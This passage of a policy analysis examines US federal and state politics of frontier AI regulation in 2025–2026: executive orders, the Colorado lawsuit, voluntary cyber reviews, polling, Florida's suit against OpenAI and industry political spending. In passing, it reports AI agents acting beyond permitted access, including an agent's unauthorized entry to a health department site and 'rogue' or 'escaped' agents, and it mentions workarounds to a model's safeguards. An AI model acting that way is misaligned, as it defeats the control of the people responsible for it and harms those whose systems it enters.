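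Trahan's revisions suggest that Democrats were bargaining as well. She accepted a ceiling on state rules while Republicans controlled the House and dropped it soon after they lost control. She may always have preferred a floor and accepted preemption to win Republican support. Advocates outside Congress are open to a similar bargain. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists narrow, conditional preemption among its principles and wants the government to verify safety itself until there is a trustworthy private industry to do it.

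### A Democratic Congress and a presidential veto

These bills will expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. Their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats decide which bills reach a vote. Democrats will be able to block another bare moratorium without Trump's agreement, which is enough to protect SB 53 from Congress for two years, though not from lawsuits.

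Passing a federal law is much harder, because Democrats will lack the votes to end debate in the Senate or to override a veto. Reconciliation would remove the need for a vote to end debate, but the president could still veto the bill. Safety duties would also be as hard to present as budget measures as Cruz's moratorium was.

Trump has a particular reason to veto a federal floor, because it would add federal duties while leaving companies subject to stricter state ones, and his complaint has been about the states. He might sign a ceiling with light federal rules, in line with the framework his White House published in March 2026. Democrats have little reason to support one, though, and the state laws remain in force if talks fail.

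Democrats could use the Republicans' method and attach AI rules to a bill that Trump doesn't want to veto. The defense bill is an obvious choice, although he vetoed one in December 2020. Congress overrode that veto with large majorities from both parties, but senators who would override a veto to protect military pay might still insist on removing the AI rules first.

A more modest option is to use a spending bill. Since 2014, Congress has used spending bills to forbid the Justice Department to spend money on interfering with state medical marijuana laws. It could also forbid the department to spend money on lawsuits against state AI laws. That would protect SB 53 without putting any new duty on developers, and Trump would have to risk a government shutdown to stop it. But its passage would be very weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, since a senator could vote for it out of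 concern about chatbots' effects on children.

Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect differences between state laws to persist but think a federal standard is possible. Democrats who are truly frightened of AI will face the hardest choice. They may want the federal government to have emergency powers soon, and a limit on how strict state rules can be may be the only way to get Trump's signature. Accepting that bargain would mean giving up California's right to go further and a popular fight with Trump, so if some of them do accept it, that will be better evidence of their concern than the 99 votes of July 2025.

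## What the federal executive has opposed, and what it has done about AI risk itself

After Republican leaders left preemption out of the defense bill in December 2025, Trump used his existing powers against state AI laws. The executive order he signed on 11 December had little legal force of its own, but it is useful evidence of what the administration opposed, because Trump gave his reasons and his departments then had to choose which laws to target.

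### The complaints in Executive Order 14365

In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official text of the order, Trump wrote that the United States was racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI. To win, American companies had to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He made three complaints about state laws:

- Fifty different sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for startups.
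- States are making companies build "ideological bias" into their models. His example was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false results.
- States sometimes regulate business outside their own borders.

None of these is about catastrophic risk. Trump did not say whether a frontier model could help kill large numbers of people. He listed things that a national framework should protect, including children, copyrights and communities, but did not include safety from catastrophe.

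The order gave several agencies work to do:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- Commerce also had to make states with listed laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows. The money at risk is for purposes other than building networks.
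- Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. A state could keep a grant by agreeing not to enforce its AI law while the grant lasted.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".
- Once Commerce published its list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have 90 days to start considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws.

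Trump did not mention SB 53 in the order, but two of these instructions could be used against it. Commerce's list had to include laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. An FCC standard would also cover disclosure, but it is doubtful that Congress gave the FCC, which regulates communications networks, any power over AI models.

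Trump also told his advisers to draft legislation, but not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure, or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the legislation, so the task force can still sue over a child safety law. Neither the exemptions nor the deal between Cruz and Blackburn earlier that year spared state frontier safety laws, which address catastrophic risks.

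### What the White House cut from the draft

A draft of the order had leaked three weeks earlier, and its first target was California's SB 53. The copy in *Rumored Trump EO* called the law "complex and burdensome" and said it rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, a report from the publication Transformer, quoted the same dismissal.

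The draft also blamed state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Sacks had accused Anthropic of almost exactly this in October. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) reports that he was involved in most of the agency work the order called for. He or someone who agreed with him therefore probably supplied the phrase.

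| | Leaked draft, November 2025 | Signed order, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Burdensome and based on speculation | Not mentioned |
| Colorado's AI Act | May force models to produce false results | Same complaint |
| Who is behind the state laws | People using fear to capture regulation | Not mentioned |
| Laws for the task force to challenge | State AI laws in general | State AI laws inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national framework |
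| States that could lose broadband money | Those with any law on Commerce's list | Those with "onerous" laws on the list |
| Exemptions from proposed preemption | None | Child safety, data centers, and states' own purchase and use of AI |

The draft is the clearest evidence that someone in the White House thought California's worries were unfounded. The reason the passage was removed is less clear. It seems unlikely that the White House changed its mind about catastrophic risk in three weeks. Lawyers may have worried that California would quote the insult in court. The drafters may also have been responding to critics in their own party, since Transformer reported a backlash from Republican governors, and the new exemptions look like concessions.

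The draft is evidence of what its writers believed, and the final order is evidence of what Trump was willing to sign. The deletion didn't give California any legal protection.

### One case, in Colorado

The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline. The Justice Department memo that created it, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), mostly repeats the order and names no state law.

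Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April over the state's AI Act, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. This was the administration's first court challenge to a state's power to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*.

The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits how far a state may treat people differently by characteristics such as race or sex. It made two arguments, which the Justice Department (2026) summarized when it intervened:

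- Colorado made companies prevent even unintentional differences in how their products affected racial groups or the sexes. To do that, a company would have to take race and sex into account, which the department considers discrimination.
- The act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, said the Justice Department would not let states make companies "infect their products with woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology". Another official said that laws like Colorado's threatened national security by making models less truthful.

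xAI had made wider claims, including that the act violated the First Amendment and interfered with interstate commerce. The department had a procedural reason to stick to equal protection. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal government has an unconditional right to join such cases once the attorney general certifies that they are important to the public, and the judge let it in the same day.

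The Colorado case is therefore a poor guide to how a challenge to SB 53 would fare. California's law doesn't ask developers to balance outcomes between groups, so the government's equal protection arguments would not work against it. The department would have to argue that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce, compels speech or conflicts with a federal law, and it has not tested any of these arguments in Colorado.

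xAI filed another, more relevant suit in December 2025, challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A trial judge refused to block the law, and xAI's appeal was pending in the spring, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. An appeals court ruling on how much a state can make AI companies disclose could also affect SB 53.

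No court has ruled on Colorado's act, but the lawsuit has kept the state from enforcing it. On 27 April, at the request of all three parties, a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the act until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The state can never penalize violations that occur before then. The order also covers any replacement that legislators passed in the same session. xAI doesn't have to file its request until 28 days after the state finishes writing its rules, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) showed no such request by mid-November.

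Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and gives those people certain rights (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It drops the earlier law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

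Colorado was already backing down before the federal government challenged its AI act. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that legislators dropped the diversity provision the Justice Department had objected to, but also that Governor Jared Polis had been asking them to revise the act for two years. The replacement had broad support in both parties. The lawsuit may have changed some details or hurried legislators along.

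### The missing list

The agencies missed the 11 March deadline for all three documents, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The FTC published its proposed statement in July. Commerce had published neither its list of state laws nor its broadband conditions by late April. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of the administration's work up to 27 August, mentions the process for identifying state laws but no published list.

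Much of the order depends on the list. Until it exists, Commerce can't disqualify states for having listed laws and the FCC's 90 days don't start, though the task force can still sue. Axios wrote that the agencies had difficult work to do on a tight schedule, since their policies would have to survive in court. Publishing a list that named SB 53 might help California show a judge that it could be harmed.

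The Justice Department appears not to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law. The laws' effective dates hardly explain this. SB 53 has been in force since January, and although New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, neither was Colorado's act when the department joined xAI's suit against it.

The administration has not made SB 53 a priority. One explanation is that it has little objection to frontier laws, which impose few burdens and which the largest developers can tolerate. Another is that it objects to them but expects to lose in court, partly because of the Supreme Court's ruling in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The leaked draft and the White House's efforts against a bill in Republican Utah favor the second explanation.

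The weak follow-through also affects how much credit states deserve for resolve. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026) found in June that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them not to do. By the time Illinois legislators voted in late May, they could see that the administration had missed its own deadlines and had gone to court over only one law, of a different type. Voting for SB 315 still took more resolve than it would have with Trump's approval, but less than the wording of his order suggests.

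### The FTC's statement about a repealed law

In a proposed policy statement, the FTC (2026) argues that a company that secretly steers its models toward ideological goals may be deceiving its customers, who expect accurate answers. It also argues that federal law may preempt a state law that pushes companies to do this. Its example was Colorado's AI Act, which the state had replaced seven weeks before the proposal. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, also reported that the law had already been replaced.

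This theory has little to do with the frontier laws. SB 53 doesn't dictate a model's answers. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) notes that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks don't raise issues for the commission. So a developer that trains its model to refuse to help hackers shouldn't be in trouble, even if it did so to keep a promise in its SB 53 framework.

EFF (2026), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. It argues that the FTC can't preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place, and that the First Amendment doesn't allow a federal agency to decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. It also thinks the vague wording would let officials improperly pressure AI companies. The administration, which objects to state rules as burdensome, would then be supervising the content of AI models itself.

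### The March framework

Trump's advisers sent Congress four pages of legislative recommendations on 20 March 2026. The document is a better guide to what the White House wants than the lawsuit is, because it didn't have to rest on a legal argument against a particular state law.

CSET found that frontier risks, meaning those from the most capable models, were "not a major focus" of the framework. The framework only suggests that appropriate agencies should understand and plan for potential national security considerations. Such planning could be useful, but the suggestion imposes no duty on developers. The Wilson Center's list of the framework's recommendations to Congress includes protecting children, preventing censorship and training workers, but does not mention catastrophic risk.

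The White House was much more specific about what states should not regulate:

- The development of AI.
- The use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it.
- Developers' liability when someone else uses their models to break the law.

SB 53 regulates how companies develop frontier models, so it would clearly be preempted. The item on liability would prevent a state from punishing a developer for a terrorist's misuse of its model. SB 53 doesn't impose such penalties, but SB 1047 could have if the developer had failed to take reasonable care. States would keep their general laws and their control over zoning and their own use of AI.

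CSET suspects that the White House wants Congress to bar states from regulating these things without regulating them federally either. If CSET is right, the dispute is probably about more than jurisdiction. Two days earlier, Blackburn had published a more demanding Republican alternative, which would have given AI developers a duty of care and preempted only the state laws that conflicted with it.

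### The voluntary review of June 2026

The White House paid more attention to frontier models once they became good at hacking. According to the Wilson Center, Anthropic's leaders told officials in March that their new model, Mythos, was an "unstoppable weapon". On 2 June, Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order focuses on models with advanced cyber capabilities, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

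Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop benchmarks, some of them classified, for deciding which models to review. The director of the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's own, then decides whether a model qualifies for review.

A developer may give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), developers and agencies can choose these partners together, and the partners get early access to improve the security of critical infrastructure. The law firm Pillsbury makes clear that the 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public might get the model even later. Some summaries instead describe the 30 days as a period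 before public release.

Trump ruled out any new "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* reports that the White House also said on social media that it was not overseeing AI models, because "that level of government overreach" would chill speech and innovation.

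An earlier version of the order went further. The review period was 90 days at one stage, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Trump was due to sign the earlier version on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). So some officials wanted more scrutiny than the president would accept.

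The review is some evidence of concern, since a government that thought advanced models were harmless would have no reason to set up classified tests for them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had voluntary agreements to test models before release for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the change when it calls the review the administration's first direct engagement with such testing. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces the CAISI program to the Biden administration. Trump's officials kept it going, which is also slight evidence of concern.

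Officials could learn more about a submitted model from the federal review than from SB 53, because federal experts examine the model itself while California's officials mostly receive documents. But a developer can legally decline the federal review, whereas SB 53 requires it to file the documents. Mondaq's article suggests that refusing the review might damage a company's reputation and attract attention from national security officials, so the review could become nearly compulsory in practice. That would depend on how much pressure officials applied, and a later administration might apply none.

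The order also addresses different dangers. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) points out that the order has no specifics on safety testing. The benchmarks might miss a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. The CAISI agreements may cover that danger, but the order doesn't address a model escaping its developer's control, which California lists as a separate catastrophic risk.

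The administration has shown less visible urgency about biological weapons. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. By late August 2026, the Wilson Center had found no new government-wide enforcement or system for DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, though it acknowledged that some of this work may be secret.

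### The executive's compulsory measures

The federal executive has imposed binding restrictions as well as seeking voluntary cooperation. In June it temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced model after the company's partners reported ways to get around the model's safeguards. SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

The restriction is good evidence that officials thought the model was dangerous in the wrong hands, especially since it presumably cost Anthropic some foreign business. But a government that cared only about staying ahead of China would also want to keep a powerful hacking tool away from foreigners, so the restriction is poor evidence that officials would accept limits on what Americans build or use.

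In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Unlike the pre-release review, which the companies can decline, the subpoenas are compulsory.

These subpoenas are the closest the executive has come to California's approach, because they require companies to explain safety incidents to the government. However, the FTC is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. It could punish a company for misleading customers about its safeguards, but it would have difficulty using that law to demand a plan for preventing a catastrophe. The Trump administration has also quarreled repeatedly with Anthropic, so a skeptic might see the investigation as a way to punish the company, though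 that explanation works less well for OpenAI.

### Which view the executive's record favors

The executive has attacked state laws mostly over ideology. The Justice Department's lawsuit and the FTC's statement both targeted Colorado's rules on discrimination, and in them neither agency called the fear of catastrophe mistaken. Trump has not fought California's view of the danger, at least in court, though a foreign government could easily conclude that he has from headlines about him fighting the states over AI.

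This gives some support to the party view, since the only state the Justice Department has challenged is run by Democrats. But the White House has also been pressuring Republican legislators. In April, Axios described its calls to state lawmakers as a "whack-a-mole approach". Dislike of regulation and diversity rules explains the executive's choices better than party loyalty does.

The jurisdiction view does not explain the executive's actions well. In March the White House proposed barring states from regulating AI development, without proposing any federal duty to replace state rules. In June, although officials were plainly worried about hacking, Trump ruled out making the review mandatory.

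The record up to the spring of 2026 fits the view that states were expressing a concern the White House didn't share, or at least didn't voice. Since then, executive officials have voiced part of that concern, and they now seem to take seriously the risk that a frontier model could do great damage to infrastructure, one of the disasters California had in mind. They have said and done much less about biological weapons, and almost nothing in public about losing control of a model.

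The executive's concern is also more closely tied to foreign rivals than California's is. CAISI's published evaluations include those of three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The early reviews will give an intelligence agency a first look at America's best hacking tools, which could help it defend the country or attack others. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove Anthropic from military work during a dispute over the company's limits on how the Pentagon could use its models.

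The Chinese government would see this as a real American fear of powerful AI, but would not find it reassuring. The fear gives Washington a reason to keep dangerous models secure, which also benefits China if terrorists would otherwise steal them, but no reason to stop building them. Allied governments might see more opportunity to cooperate, because CAISI carried out its preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute.

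## Who supports and who opposes the state laws

Most of the evidence so far comes from what politicians did. Pollsters have also asked the public about AI regulation, but the answers depend heavily on the question.

### Polls on regulation and preemption

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of a national panel of adults. In the summer of 2026, 68 percent, including 58 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent said it had done too much. But when the center asked in the spring who should take the lead, 52 percent chose the federal government and 15 percent chose the states.

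The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, which the think tank ran with YouGov in November 2025, found that voters opposed, by three to one, a provision in a military spending bill that would "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". This seems to contradict that second answer, which on its own looks like support for Trump's single national standard. The institute's earlier poll on the ten-year moratorium, which the Journal of Cyber Policy reprinted in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, had almost the same result.

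| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies and YouGov, 2025 | 763 people who voted in 2024 | Support or oppose the moratorium on state AI regulation | 18% support, 55% oppose |
| Institute for Family Studies and YouGov, November 2025 | American voters | Support or oppose using a military spending bill to block states from regulating AI | 19% support, 57% oppose, 24% unsure |
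| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | Whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI | 52% federal, 15% state, 33% unsure |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | Whether government regulation of AI has been insufficient, excessive or about right | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |

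The answers are compatible. The federal government can lead without states having to stop, and the institute asked about blocking the states without mentioning any federal rules in return. Someone who wanted floor preemption could choose the federal government in one poll and oppose blocking the states in the other. Neither pollster asked whether people would give up SB 53 for a federal law as strict as the FRONTIER Act, which is the choice Congress may face.

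Other poll questions get even more lopsided answers. In September 2025 the Institute for Family Studies asked whether Congress should put making chatbots safer for children ahead of helping the AI industry, for example through preemption. Voters chose child safety by nine to one. Hardly anyone would choose an industry over children, so the result is little evidence of who voters think should regulate frontier models. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that calls preemption a Big Tech push, reported in *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet* that 79 percent of independents wanted Democratic leaders to oppose preemption, while 4 percent wanted them to support it. Both groups argue against preemption, and an opponent of state laws could probably get more support for it by asking about fifty conflicting sets of rules.

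### What people are worried about

The Annenberg researchers asked respondents how AI would affect 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy, where 69 percent expected a negative effect, followed by children's safety online (61 percent) and jobs (58 percent). Thirty-eight percent expected a negative effect on household utility costs. None of the 13 areas covered weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure or losing control of a model, so the 68 percent who want more regulation may want it mostly for reasons unrelated to SB 53.

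When YouGov asked Americans in 2025 about the possibility that AI would end the human race, roughly four in ten said they were concerned. But people may say they are concerned about something when a pollster brings it up, even if they hardly ever think about it.

The two Annenberg surveys also help to separate these worries, because 1,241 people answered both. In about four months, opposition to new data centers in respondents' own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65 to 68 percent, within the margin of error. Between the two surveys, Anthropic announced Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, with little visible effect on public demand for regulation. The second survey ended in July, before the autumn's disclosures about rogue agents.

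Polls on topics closer to frontier safety find a lot of support. Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* describes a large survey in which voters in political battlegrounds strongly favored a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test, both of which go further than SB 53. *New Polling*, from the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, found in January 2026 that 55 percent of voters in battleground Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, while 19 percent were more excited. However, "risks" can cover anything from a lost job to a pandemic.

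Few people seem to base their votes on AI policy. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, cites an NBC News poll from March in which 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. She also cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, in which AI had gained more importance than any of the other 38 issues but still ranked only 29th. Americans across the country would apparently accept safety rules for frontier models, but politicians have risked few votes by ignoring the subject.

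### Republicans who broke with the White House

The three states with frontier AI laws have Democratic governors and legislatures. But many Republicans in other states do not side with Trump, so party loyalty alone does not explain the dispute.

Republican voters are divided on preemption. In a November poll by the Institute for Family Studies, 43 percent of people who had voted for Trump opposed blocking the states, 25 percent supported it, as the president does, and 32 percent were unsure. The institute advertised the poll as showing majorities against preemption in both parties, but 43 percent is not a majority.

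Democrats' answers don't follow party lines neatly either. They have good reason to distrust federal regulation under Trump. *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), a December 2025 survey of 1,800 registered voters for the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of big technology companies, found that 39 percent of all voters did not trust his administration at all to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. Yet Democrats told Annenberg by 57 to 15 percent that the federal government should lead. If they were simply choosing the level of government their party controlled, more of them would have chosen the states.

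Republican officials also campaigned against the 2025 moratorium. Forty attorneys general from both parties, including those of Tennessee and Ohio, wrote to Congress in May to oppose it. In late June, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked House and Senate leaders to remove it from the budget bill. When preemption was proposed again in November, 36 attorneys general wrote again.

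These letters are strong evidence that Republicans value state power, but only weak evidence that they fear catastrophe. In their May letter, the attorneys general defended laws on explicit deepfakes, election deception, spam calls and rent-setting software, so a governor could sign such a letter without having any opinion about SB 53.

In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia sponsored a bill that would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. The White House pressed him to drop it, and a memo reportedly called the bill unfixable. It did not become law. Fiefia kept criticizing the administration's position and the AI industry's political money, and he won his race for the state Senate on the day of Utah's June primaries, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He said he would keep working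 on AI in the state Senate.

Party loyalty doesn't easily explain either side of this dispute. Fiefia had nothing obvious to gain from fighting a president of his own party, and the White House attacked a transparency bill written by a Republican. But Utah's legislature didn't pass the bill, and one legislator's persistence doesn't show that the state government supported it. Fiefia's experience may even have taught other Republicans that such bills bring trouble from Washington.

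### Florida's case against OpenAI

James Uthmeier, Florida's Republican attorney general, announced an investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and said that AI should not lead to "an existential crisis or our ultimate demise", according to Jacksonville Today's *Florida’s attorney general launches probe into OpenAI* (2026). In June he sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deceptive practices, negligence and creating a public nuisance.

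Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). At that point the case was mostly about ordinary consumer protection. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

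Two weeks later, on 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also asked it to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to hold users' attention. The evidence in his motion included the Hugging Face hack, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

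OpenAI had recently announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Florida's lawyers used this against the company, writing that the defendants had publicly endorsed such an injunction and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the whole industry, not just one company. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

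Florida's request, as written, went far beyond what SB 53 lets California do, and it relied on a general law against unfair and deceptive practices that no legislator had written with rogue agents in mind. The request carried little political risk for Uthmeier. He was running for a full term in November, suing a California technology company is popular, and a judge would have to take responsibility for the injunction. Even so, he put escaped agents at the center of an argument he could have made about children alone. He wouldn't have done that if he thought voters or judges would laugh at the danger.

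Florida's Republicans are also divided. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Leading the Future, a political network that wants federal rules to override state AI laws, funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor.

### How the companies' positions changed

The interest explanation predicts that companies will support the laws that help them and oppose the ones that cost them money. Much of what the main companies did fits this prediction.

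| | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs | Endorsed it shortly before the final vote | Criticized the June text as too broad; welcomed the version Hochul agreed to |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and asked for federal rules | Did not endorse it; wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements | Welcomed the version Hochul agreed to, while asking for a federal law |
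| Google | Opposed it | Said little itself; trade groups it belongs to lobbied against the bill | Said little itself |
| Meta | Opposed it, largely for its effect on openly released models | Called the signed law a positive step | Belonged to an industry alliance that called the bill unworkable |
| Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) | Campaigned hard against it | Praised its treatment of startups but objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI | A partner publicly called the bill stupid |

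Between 2024 and 2025, the laws changed more than the companies' positions did. Every company discussed here except Anthropic opposed SB 1047, but the later laws mostly require documents that large developers were already publishing. A company that didn't believe in the danger could therefore have opposed SB 1047 and still accepted the later laws.

Anthropic was also less bold early on than it is reputed to be. It supported SB 1047 only tentatively, and after legislators had accepted many of its changes, including removing a proposed state agency. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply with the bill, said more plainly that California should probably pass it.

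Self-interest explains the positions of OpenAI and Anthropic less well in 2026. OpenAI dropped its reservations about some California bills, and Anthropic backed the Massachusetts evaluations despite their cost. Defending the existing light rules would have been easier for both companies. They may still have acted out of self-interest, if they expected strict rules to hurt their rivals more or wanted to look responsible after a bad year of incidents.

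Company lobbying is a good explanation for why the final laws are weak, but it doesn't explain why legislators passed any. California's legislature passed SB 1047 against the wishes of most of the companies the bill would have covered, and New York's passed a similar bill the following year.

### The money behind each side

In August 2025, opponents of state regulation in the AI industry launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with about $100 million. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Citation Needed, which tracks technology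 companies' political spending, notes that an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which, according to WYSU, opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress "without adequate federal safeguards". Anthropic said it didn't want to do nothing while so much money went to opponents of regulation. Public First and Leading the Future each have separate committees for Democrats and Republicans.

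The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a safely Democratic Manhattan district. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that three other AI-focused committees spent nearly $19 million supporting him. In the June primary, Micah Lasher won 39 percent of the vote and Bores 35 percent, according to City & State (2026).

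Bores lost to Lasher even though AI committees spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a moratorium on building data centers, so the result wasn't a defeat for the act. He had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York City. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he wouldn't take direction from either of them.

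Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash nearly got him elected. Bores said the race had turned a minor issue into a leading one. Both men have reasons to see it that way, and the $19 million of advertising in his favor is a simpler explanation for Bores's rise.

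Leading the Future may have cared less about the seat than about influencing other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". Legislators who regulate AI without the industry's agreement can expect attacks, though Public First may help those who work with it. Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers, Newsday (2026) reported. It didn't deter the Illinois House, which voted for SB 315 with no votes against four weeks before Bores's primary.

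Win rates are a poor measure of either network's influence because many of the candidates they backed were going to win anyway. According to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries by the summer, and Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how the cryptocurrency industry's committees spread small sums among safe candidates to reward loyalty and improve the committees' win record.

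Voters also often didn't know that an ad was connected to AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that before the Texas primary in March, a Leading the Future committee spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China. Gober won the nomination, but his win doesn't show that voters opposed AI regulation.

### What the November elections show

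Democrats won the 2026 midterms by a wide margin. A client note from the law firm WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), lists 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats for Democrats and 44 for Republicans, with a few races undecided. By White's count, AI committees had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

The industry did badly in the races where money could have mattered. Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning, and the side backed by crypto and AI committees lost nine of them. Much of the committees' money came from crypto, so the count is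 only a rough guide to AI's influence. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

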